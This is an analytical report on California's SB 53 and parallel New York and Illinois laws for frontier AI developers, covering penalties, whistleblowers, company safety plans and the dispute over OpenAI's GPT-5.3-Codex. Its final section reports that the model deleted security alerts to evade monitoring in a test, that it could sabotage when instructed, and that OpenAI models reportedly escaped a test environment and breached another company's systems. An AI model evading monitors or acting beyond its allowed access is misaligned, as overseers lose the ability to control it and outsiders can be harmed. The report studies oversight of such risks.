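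| Who pays for administration | No charge to developers in the act | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Yearly incident reports start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

These penalties are small for the companies that could face them. Any company that must have a plan in 2026 had revenue of over $500 million the year before, so California's maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. If delaying a release by one week cost a company with $600 million in annual revenue a tenth of that week's revenue, the delay would cost more than the maximum penalty for breaking its plan. The difference would be even larger for the biggest developers.

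But a single episode could involve several violations. A company that skipped a promised test, publicly denied skipping it and failed to report a resulting incident could owe up to $3 million in California. In New York or Illinois, it could owe up to $7 million if the court treated the second and third violations as "subsequent" ones. The acts have no rule for counting violations, so it isn't clear whether a company that skips the same test for five models has broken the law once or five times.

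The attorney general may also have to prove that the law covers the company. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, but California keeps no such list. The Institute for Law & AI counted one publicly known large frontier developer, OpenAI, as of 26 January 2026, while Brookings estimated five to eight. Developers don't always disclose how much computing power they used. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology, when it recommends new definitions, to consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered.

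A member of the public can't sue a company for breaking its plan. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits over violations of their acts, and California lets only the attorney general recover the penalty. California separately lets employees sue if they suffer retaliation.

The penalty clauses allow only monetary penalties. They don't authorize the attorney general to ask a court to stop a release or make a company repeat its tests. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a danger involves no violation of law. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use.

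### What companies have to tell the state

In California, companies send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can sue. The office may forward an incident report to other state agencies but doesn't have to, and it must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. New York's office must at least consider sending such reports to the attorney general. Illinois handles this best, because companies there must report an incident to the attorney general and the emergency agency at the same time.

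California gives companies 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, starting when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. Warnings of imminent danger are due within 24 hours and go to the appropriate authority for the incident, which might be the police.

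Incident reports will probably reveal few cases where a company broke its own safety plan. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened, and the fourth involves a model deceiving its developer. A company that skips a promised test has no incident to report if nothing goes wrong. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the three states only have to review reports from developers.

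California's office may also let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, even if the federal rule doesn't require them to report anything to California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives New York the same option but requires companies to send the state a copy of whatever they send to the federal government.

The confidential summaries on internal use could give the state an earlier warning, because they can cover models that the company hasn't released. If a plan promises a new assessment every quarter and two quarters pass without a summary, an official could ask why. But SB 53 requires the office to review only incident reports, not these summaries. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the act doesn't expressly provide for sending them to the attorney general. New York's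 office may share such summaries with other agencies.

### Who can safely blow the whistle?

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company skipped a step in its plan. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency, and breaking a safety plan is now such a violation. SB 53 also protects employees who warn of a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken the law, but only if they are "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

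Under SB 53, a programmer on a product team who learns that her company skipped a promised test can report this to the attorney general, and the company may not punish her for it. If the company ran every promised test but she still thinks the model could help someone start a pandemic, the law probably doesn't protect her for reporting that, because handling risk isn't part of her job. A contractor who ran the tests would probably have no protection in either case. This is a serious omission because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, AI companies often hire contractors to test their models' safeguards. The institute also thinks the courts may have to decide who counts as a covered employee. Read broadly, the term could include anyone who works on information security.

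Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses quarterly with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company may be able to work out who made a report, especially if only a few people can use the channel.

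California's labor commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company at the threshold of $500 million a year. A lawsuit by the employee is probably a stronger deterrent. If a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can recover attorney's fees if she wins, and a court can order temporary relief while the case continues.

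Illinois requires an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. California's SB 53 already requires all three, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as going beyond California's rules. The important difference is that Illinois's general Whistleblower Act protects any employee who tells a government agency, in good faith, about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. In Illinois, a programmer who feared a pandemic could therefore report it without having a safety job or showing that more than 50 people might be hurt. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly also extends that protection to employees who disclose violations of the new AI act.

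New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there rely on the state's general whistleblower law. This may leave them better off than employees in California because, according to the Institute for Law & AI, the general law covers contractors and dangers that don't involve illegal conduct.

In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, reported that early drafts of California's bill protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025, in the last weeks before the bill passed, limited the new protection to employees in safety roles. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy complained that a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk might cause. The outlet gives little weight to the general law on reporting violations, so it makes the protection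 seem narrower than it is. But Rosenberg's complaint is fair for risks that involve no violation. Although an employee needs only "reasonable cause" for her belief, she would still have to judge whether a new kind of accident could injure more than 50 people.

In reply, Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that protecting too many people would make it more likely that some would treat the companies unfairly. He wanted to protect the public while respecting the companies' concerns about trade secrets and being "dragged in public". Senator Wiener, another supporter, called the law "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be legal.

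Gandhi's concern about publicity doesn't justify much of the narrowing. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but doesn't expressly protect going to the press. It also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. Wiener is right that the law goes beyond California's general rule, but the Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads already protect employees and contractors who report safety hazards. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with giving employees a secure channel and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights, but finds its protections inadequate.

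### The agencies and their resources

None of the three acts sets staffing levels or a budget for the agencies that receive these reports. SB 53, unlike the other two, doesn't charge developers a share of the costs, so California's work presumably depends on the state's ordinary budget. The Institute for Law & AI argues that both the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general need access to specialized expertise and should work closely together. The Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with emergencies, but an official there might have to judge whether a model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

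California's first official figures are due from 1 January 2027, a year after the law took effect. The Office of Emergency Services must then report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from covered employees. Both will publish only anonymized totals, and neither has to say how many companies followed their plans. New York's reports, which start in 2028, must also include anything else the new office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the office could choose to discuss compliance.

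New York's office can impose fines only over the disclosure statement and unpaid charges. A missing or false statement costs a developer $1,000 a day. If a company breaks its safety plan, the office has to leave any lawsuit to the attorney general. Some accounts can make the office sound more powerful. Davis Wright Tremaine credits the department with "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", but only the rulemaking power is broad. Government Technology, a trade publication, reported when Governor Hochul signed the original act that the office would "assess large frontier developers". The amended act doesn't require the office to evaluate a developer's safety, and it uses "assessed" only for billing developers their share of the costs.

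### Is there any systematic check?

Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that SB 53 lacks any systematic means of verification, and it expects enforcement only in "fairly egregious cases". The act's text supports the complaint, since it gives no office the job of comparing a company's plan with its conduct and no power to inspect a company or demand its test records. An attorney general who suspected a breach would need investigative powers from other laws. Companies must keep unredacted copies of their documents for five years, but SB 53 doesn't specify who may ask to see them.

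When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the bill a "trust-but-verify" approach, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The law makes some verification possible, because outsiders can compare a company's plan with its transparency reports, and employees can report what the published documents leave out. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes much of the whistleblower section but calls the whistleblower protections a critical oversight mechanism. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the law is a good first step, because independent experts can now criticize what companies publish.

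These checks work better when a company cancels a promised test than when it runs the test halfheartedly. The engineers who expected to run a canceled test will know, but fewer people may notice a halfhearted one, and they may disagree about whether it broke the plan. An employee also has to risk her career to report a breach, and the public sees only a summary of the results.

Illinois will require yearly outside audits starting in 2028. New York's office might be able to provide some of the benefit of an audit through its rulemaking power, for example by requiring each company to list the promises in its plan and state whether it kept them. Companies would still be reporting on themselves, but a false answer could bring a penalty, and the attorney general would have a specific claim to investigate.

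## What have companies published and changed since the California law took effect?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have each published or updated a safety plan since December 2025, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have clearly named a document as their plan under SB 53. All five had voluntary policies before the law took effect, and they based much of the new material on those policies. The companies name similar dangers and describe how they test for them before release. In nearly every case, the company itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

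### Who published what, and when

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to release a plan for complying with the California law. In its announcement, Anthropic said much of the plan developed from practices it had followed for years under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy dating from 2023. It uses the new framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, and has kept the older policy to set out what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

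xAI, the company behind Grok, dated its plan 30 December 2025, two days before the deadline. xAI (2025) states in it that the plan complies with SB 53. Most of this looks like relabelling. The opening sentences, the division of risk into malicious use and loss of control, and the promise of "quantitative thresholds" had all appeared in the Risk Management Framework that xAI (2025) published in August, before SB 53 had passed. The December version added California's definition of catastrophic risk. Six months later xAI (2026) brought in a heavily rewritten version, effective 30 June 2026.

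OpenAI took much longer to name its plan. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is explicitly its plan for California, on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law began to require one. If OpenAI was complying before then, it must have used another document, probably its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2025) dates to December 2023. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog claimed in February that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a claim that partly involved the wording of that older framework and that OpenAI disputes.

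Google and Meta updated policies they already had. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is the fourth version of a policy from May 2024, and Google never identifies it as a California plan. Meta tied its first policy to the 2024 Seoul commitments, as it explained in version 1.1. It renamed the second version the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and describes it there as an update of its own policy.

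Microsoft and Amazon also had policies before the law took effect, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). This comparison, by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists both among twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. It doesn't show whether either company has adopted a plan for California, or whether the law requires one. Brookings' estimate of the companies covered includes Microsoft, but CSIS's list of models above the size threshold includes none by Microsoft or Amazon.

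| Company | Earlier policy | Document since December 2025 | New or relabelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | New document, largely existing practice |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Frontier AI Framework, 30 December 2025; new version 30 June 2026 | Mostly relabelled, then rewritten |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | New document that applies parts of the existing policy |
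| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Update, with no mention of its status in California |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, linked to the 2024 Seoul commitments | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 8 April 2026 | Renamed and expanded |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Policies in place by December 2025 | Unclear which document, if any, serves in California | Unclear |

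The label could matter in court because California can penalize a large developer for breaking "its own" safety plan. If Google broke a promise in version 3.1, the attorney general might first have to show that this document was Google's plan. Google could hardly deny that the document fits the statutory definition, but it might argue that a different document is its plan.

A company that publishes a voluntary policy separately from its California plan can't be sure that the ambitious promises in that policy will remain voluntary. SB 53 has no rule for deciding which document counts as the company's "frontier AI framework", and an attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy is also one if it describes how the company manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI makes this argument easier by referring readers of its California plan to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of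 how it decides on releases.

### What the plans promise

The table compares each plan's dangers, thresholds and tests, and what the company promises to do if a model crosses a threshold. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Anthropic row is based on the company's announcement of its plan.

| Plan | Named risks | Thresholds for action | Tests before release | Promise if a threshold is crossed |
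|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cyberattacks, CBRN, sabotage by AI, loss of control | Tiers of capability | Evaluations against the tiers | Describes an approach to mitigations; the announcement mentions no release condition |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation | Evaluations that signal whether a model may have reached a new tier | No deployment unless safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level |
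| Google | Cyberattacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | "Critical" capability levels, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks | Full assessment before a new model's first external release, with an exception for low-risk releases | External release only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Moderate or lower, high, critical | Chosen for each model, usually run before safeguards are added | Release only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
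| xAI, December 2025 | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyberattacks; loss of control | Two numerical limits | Named benchmarks and an internal test | Meeting the limits is a condition of release, but benefits may outweigh a benchmark's result |
| xAI, June 2026 | Cyberattacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | No numbers | Evaluations on unnamed benchmarks | Release only if xAI finds the risk acceptable |

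OpenAI describes its thresholds in some detail. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it helps a novice create a known threat meaningfully more than unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would. It reaches the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention once connected to equipment. But OpenAI doesn't specify which tier makes a model too dangerous to release, or which safeguards each tier requires. It promises to hold back a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but sets no fixed limit for what is acceptable. Whether a model has reached a threshold also depends partly on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

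Google has a similar rule. When a model reaches a critical level, its staff must also write a safety case, an argument that others can assess for why the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. They may consider what competitors have released. If a rival's public model has weak safeguards and already gives amateurs dangerous help with pathogens, Google could reason that its own equally capable model adds little risk. This is sound as a calculation of marginal risk, but it also means that one careless company can lower the standard a more careful one has to meet, even if neither changes its plan.

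Meta states its release condition more plainly. It promises not to release a high-risk model, meaning one that could substantially contribute to one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios, until safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. In one scenario, a model finds and exploits software flaws much faster or at much lower cost than teams of human experts, who would need a month or more to find them. Meta chooses its tests according to a model's abilities and the latest research, rather than using a fixed set. For models in the critical category, it promises to protect the weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

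Of these documents, xAI's December plan came closest to setting a pass mark, with two numerical limits. The first required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal biology and chemistry test that xAI had developed with the biosecurity organization SecureBio. The second required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The second limit was very lenient, since a model could lie almost half the time and still pass, but an employee could tell from the test result whether a model had met it.

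In the June version, xAI removed both numbers and the names of the benchmarks. The document has no changelog and doesn't explain the removal. If it is still xAI's plan for California, the company had to publish a justification in the document or elsewhere. The new text also doesn't describe how xAI uses third parties to assess its models, which is one of SB 53's ten subjects. It does mention interviews with experts and expert red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

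Some of the June changes are improvements. In December, xAI relied on basic refusals to prevent cyberattacks because outside assessments put its models below a human professional. By June, it accepted that frontier models could meaningfully help attackers, and it described filters and monitoring as well as refusals. It also promised a full risk assessment at least once a year and dropped the clause that let the benefits of a release outweigh a bad benchmark result. The new release condition is stricter on paper, since xAI "will only proceed" if it finds the risks acceptable. But a violation would be harder to prove, because an attorney general would need to know how xAI's managers reached their decision, whereas under the December plan a test result could have been strong evidence.

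xAI's text also suggests how easily a company can meet a demand for a written plan. Two consecutive sentences on deciding whether to accept a risk match, word for word, two in the plan OpenAI had published a month earlier. In one of them, xAI promises to review the "risk tiers" for each category of risk. OpenAI sets out such tiers in its plan, but xAI doesn't. The companies may have drawn on a common source, but an engineer at xAI who wanted to follow that sentence would not find any tiers to review.

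### Checking one release: Meta's Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark, its first major model under the new policy, on 8 April 2026. The same day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the updated policy and a "Safety & Preparedness Report" for the model. The policy lists what such a report will contain, and most of the items correspond to what SB 53 requires in a transparency report.

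| SB 53's requirement | What Meta promises |
|---|---|
| Publish before or when the model is deployed | Publish "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment" |
| Summarize the assessments of catastrophic risk | Describe the risk assessment for each area of risk |
| Summarize the results | Give evaluation results and a rating of critical, high, or moderate or lower |
| State how far third parties were involved | Describe the access given to inside and outside evaluators |
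| Describe other steps taken under the plan | Describe safeguards, internal review and the reasons for the release decision |
| Explain redactions as far as secrecy allows | Explain redactions unless doing so creates undue risk |
| Give basic product details, such as languages and a way to contact the company | Not on the list |

A report with everything Meta promised would meet most of the law's requirements on risk and go beyond them in places. For instance, Meta promises to disclose known problems that make its tests a poor guide to real use, which SB 53 doesn't require. The company would still have to add the product details. The list shows what Meta promised to publish about Muse Spark, but it doesn't establish that the report contained all of it.

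The timing complies with the law if Muse Spark had no earlier deployment. But Meta's policy allows "controlled deployments", in which a small percentage of users try a model before its general release. Meta promises a preliminary assessment before some of these trials but publishes its findings only with the general release. If Meta gave a new model to 2 percent of its users, its transparency report would be late unless the trial was mainly an evaluation, which SB 53 doesn't count as deployment.

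Fortune (2026) repeats Meta's claim that it evaluated Muse Spark extensively under its updated policy before deployment. Meta published that policy on launch day, so outsiders could not have compared the testing with the policy before then. Fortune also cites one result, a 98 percent refusal rate on a benchmark related to biological weapons. This measures how well the safeguards work on those requests, but not how much the model could help someone who got past them or how it would respond to a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 64 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, and estimating it would require red-teaming results.

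SB 53 may not have required the report. Meta claims that its new methods match the abilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing, so Muse Spark may fall below the law's size threshold. If it does, Meta published the report voluntarily, and the report is little evidence of whether companies comply with SB 53. It would, however, illustrate how a capable model can fall outside a law whose threshold is based on computing operations.

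### How outside graders rate the plans

*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, finds that the five companies have published fuller plans but that these have "weak teeth". The institute objects that the plans sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, and clarity about who makes the decisions. It rates Anthropic's plan as comparatively detailed and credits the company for committing to third-party audits.

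The companies' own documents largely support this verdict. xAI removed its two numerical limits, while OpenAI and Google mostly describe their thresholds in words. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek outside input, which doesn't commit it to doing so in any particular case. Google assigns decisions to an "appropriate governance function" without naming it. Meta's policy, by contrast, names the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk as the people who can approve a release or demand more tests. Both are Meta executives, so this makes responsibility clearer but doesn't provide an independent check.

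A separate review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaches a similar conclusion about Google. It considers the update an improvement, especially the new lower capability levels and the stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals. But it finds the governance section thin and objects that Google still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. The governance section is a single paragraph in which Google says it has a comprehensive structure and defined responsibilities but describes neither.

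These assessments can't show whether companies have become safer since January. The Seoul Commitment Tracker and SaferAI, which gave the companies mostly poor marks, used their own criteria, so their scores might differ from the institute's only because the grading differed. Graders can also give a company credit for a detailed plan even if they can't tell whether the company follows it. Adherence is harder to grade because most of the evidence is inside the company.

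### Did the law lead Anthropic to drop its promise to pause?

On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The reason seems to be that if a rival is close behind, Anthropic would lose its position by pausing and wouldn't stop the rival from building an equally dangerous model.

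Competition is a more convincing explanation than the law, although the timing fits the fear that companies will avoid strong promises once a state can penalize them for breaking one. The pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, and the company had named a different document as its plan for California, so breaking the pledge would probably not have counted as breaking the plan. Even if it had, the maximum penalty is tiny compared with the cost of pausing development at a leading AI company.

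SB 53 could still have played some part. Anthropic's lawyers might have worried that a court would treat the voluntary policy as a second safety plan. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may also apply to a company's voluntary policies. If Anthropic no longer intended to pause, keeping the pledge public could have exposed it to a claim that it was misleading people. The law would then have discouraged a promise the company didn't mean to keep, and the public is better off knowing it can't rely on such a promise.

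When Anthropic announced its California plan in December, it argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified. Two months later, Anthropic openly abandoned one of its best-known commitments in a published policy, apparently because of competition. SB 53 did not prevent the change because it lets companies choose which commitments to put in their plans and revise them later.

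The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the changes in version 3.0. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public in April, after dropping the pledge, which suggests it was still willing to give up revenue for safety. But withholding a finished model is different from pausing the development of the next one. When Anthropic decides case by case, outsiders can't know in advance when to expect a pause, as they could under the pledge.

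The xAI case is better evidence that binding plans discourage specific promises, because xAI removed its numerical limits from the document it had named as its California plan. But xAI rewrote the whole document at the same time and took much of the new structure from European rules.

### Why it is hard to credit or blame the California law

SB 53 clearly caused companies to publish some of their safety plans. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic and xAI published plans that name the law, and OpenAI later wrote one to meet its requirements. The law's effect on the companies' safety policies is harder to identify, because they were already writing and revising such policies. METR traces the practice to September 2023. A week before Newsom signed SB 53, Google released version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn,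 King and Dragan, 2025) presented this version as covering more risks with a more refined assessment process. Google might have continued in that direction without the law.

The other complication is the European Union's AI Act, which puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. An accompanying code of practice explains how to assess and limit "systemic" risks. OpenAI uses one document for both California's law and the EU code. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller plans to approaching deadlines in both the US and the EU. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model plan for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on sources that include SB 53. A company that followed it would mostly be following the EU code, but would also satisfy much of California's law.

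The wording of the companies' plans suggests which law shaped some passages. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include the manipulation of public opinion. When xAI added "harmful manipulation" to its plan in June, it cited the EU code as the source of the term, so the code probably prompted the addition. OpenAI's promise to publish material changes and their justifications within 30 days matches a rule in SB 53. Meta promises to give "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and to keep employees informed about concerns they have reported. SB 53 requires both and probably influenced these promises, although Meta doesn't name it as the reason.

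Such clues can explain where a sentence came from, but they can't show that a company tests its models differently. That would take records from before and after 1 January 2026 of which tests the company ran on comparable models, how long outside testers had, and how often a result delayed a release or led to new safeguards. Even then, any increase in testing might be partly due to changes in the models. A company would have good reason to test more for cyberattacks in 2026 than in 2025 if its models had become much better at carrying them out.

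Companies that California's SB 53 doesn't cover could serve as a comparison group. METR's list of twelve companies includes Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42, some of which may fall below the law's revenue or computing thresholds. If the companies below the thresholds made the same changes at the same time as OpenAI and Google, the law probably wasn't the main cause. The comparison would be imperfect, since smaller companies have fewer staff to write policies and may follow the leading companies.

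Researchers could test whether the law discourages strong promises by tracking the promises that companies remove from their binding plans. If a company keeps the promise in a voluntary policy, it probably removed it from the plan to avoid legal liability. If it drops the promise everywhere, competition or a change of mind becomes a more likely reason. This test works for Anthropic's pledge to pause only if the pledge was once in the company's California plan too.

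New York's requirement for more detailed plans takes effect on 1 January 2027, which will provide another test. If companies' plans become more specific around that date and the European rules haven't changed, the wording of the state's law is a plausible cause. California could create a similar test by setting a clear standard for detail with a known start date, so that researchers could compare plans before and after it. Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, list the level of detail in safety plans among the choices California makes as it puts SB 53 into practice.

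## What happened when OpenAI was accused of breaking its own plan?

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that the company's own safety plan required. OpenAI replied that it had complied, and that the passage was ambiguous and had a narrower meaning than the Midas Project claimed. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

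### The accusation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which was probably its California plan at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that the company had no definitive evidence of High capability. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main hacking tests, so the company couldn't rule out High capability and treated the model as High as a precaution.

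A High rating in cybersecurity triggers several safeguards. The disputed ones protect against misalignment, which here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The rule concerns "large-scale internal deployment", meaning OpenAI's own use of the model, so OpenAI could have broken it without releasing the model to customers, although public discussion focused on the release.

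Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's safety report. The company disclosed that it monitored internal use asynchronously, so the monitoring could detect bad behavior but not reliably stop it. It conceded that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report described in its framework. In a note, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber capability came with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

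### What the framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts most of its rules in tables that list each dangerous capability with the risk it creates and the safeguards it requires. Four passages are relevant to the dispute.

| Passage | What it contains | Whose reading it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy | Midas Project |
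| Risks of such a model | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of every other risk | OpenAI |
| Response to long-range autonomy | A report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also rated High or Critical in any category | OpenAI, weakly |
| Ways to meet the misalignment standard | Five options, one of which is to show that the model can't act autonomously | Midas Project |

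The entry on safeguards limits misuse safeguards to external deployment and misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, but it has no autonomy condition. If OpenAI had also wanted to limit the misalignment safeguards to autonomous models, it could have added a few words there.

OpenAI's reading does explain why the safeguards exist. The only misalignment risk listed for a model at this level involves long-range autonomy, and under the framework, staff are supposed to identify how harm could plausibly occur before choosing safeguards. If a model can't act for long without direction, it arguably doesn't pose the risk the safeguards are meant to control.

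However, one of the listed options for meeting the misalignment standard is to show that the model lacks autonomy. If the standard applied only to models with long-range autonomy, as this reading holds, no model subject to it could use that option. The passages fit together better if the standard applies to every model rated High in cybersecurity that OpenAI uses internally at scale. OpenAI would then have had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, rather than assume that the rule didn't apply.

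Still, the ambiguity had been pointed out before the accusation, so OpenAI didn't invent it to get out of trouble. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong about the April 2025 version, noted that the misalignment safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy, and that the text was unclear. The commentary calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety", so its author had no wish to help the company. That makes it better evidence of ambiguity than anything written after the accusation. However, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's own tracking.

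### Did OpenAI show that the model lacked autonomy?

Under either reading, OpenAI's defense depends on what GPT-5.3-Codex could do. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on proxy evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed this. A proxy evaluation measures something related to the ability in question. OpenAI used proxies because, as it acknowledged in its safety report, it had no robust test or set threshold for long-range autonomy.

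The safety report gives mixed evidence of long-horizon autonomy. The model succeeded at least once in 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, or 80 percent, compared with 53 percent for the previous Codex model. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it to test planning and recovery from errors.

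One simulated attack came close to the danger described in the framework, a model that gets around monitoring. GPT-5.3-Codex had set off so many alerts that the system blocked it from finishing the task. It found a key in a log, used it to enter the security monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the attack. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model tried similar things without success. The test shows that the model could interfere with badly secured monitoring, but not that it would turn on OpenAI, because the network was artificial and the test asked the model to attack.

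Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert misbehavior but a greater ability to carry out sabotage when told to. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI was making that kind of argument about autonomy.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of ability, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because its tests hadn't found any. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have put the misalignment safeguards in place. The framework doesn't clearly require equal caution, but imperfect tests were a weak basis for claiming that the model lacked autonomy.

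The Midas Project made a similar objection, noting that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Leading those benchmarks can't prove long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense, because a model can work for hours on ordinary software and still fail to carry out a major cyberattack.

### What has happened since

The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing California's laws, including those on AI safety, but couldn't comment on investigations. That reply doesn't show whether the state took up the complaint.

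OpenAI promised in February to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. Since 28 May, however, its plan for California has been a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as also including practices beyond what the law requires. If it regards the misalignment rule as one of those extra practices, breaking the rule in future may not violate the California plan.

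The dispute revived in July, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026). The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. If they did have long-range autonomy, the plan would require the safeguards under both OpenAI's reading and the Midas Project's.

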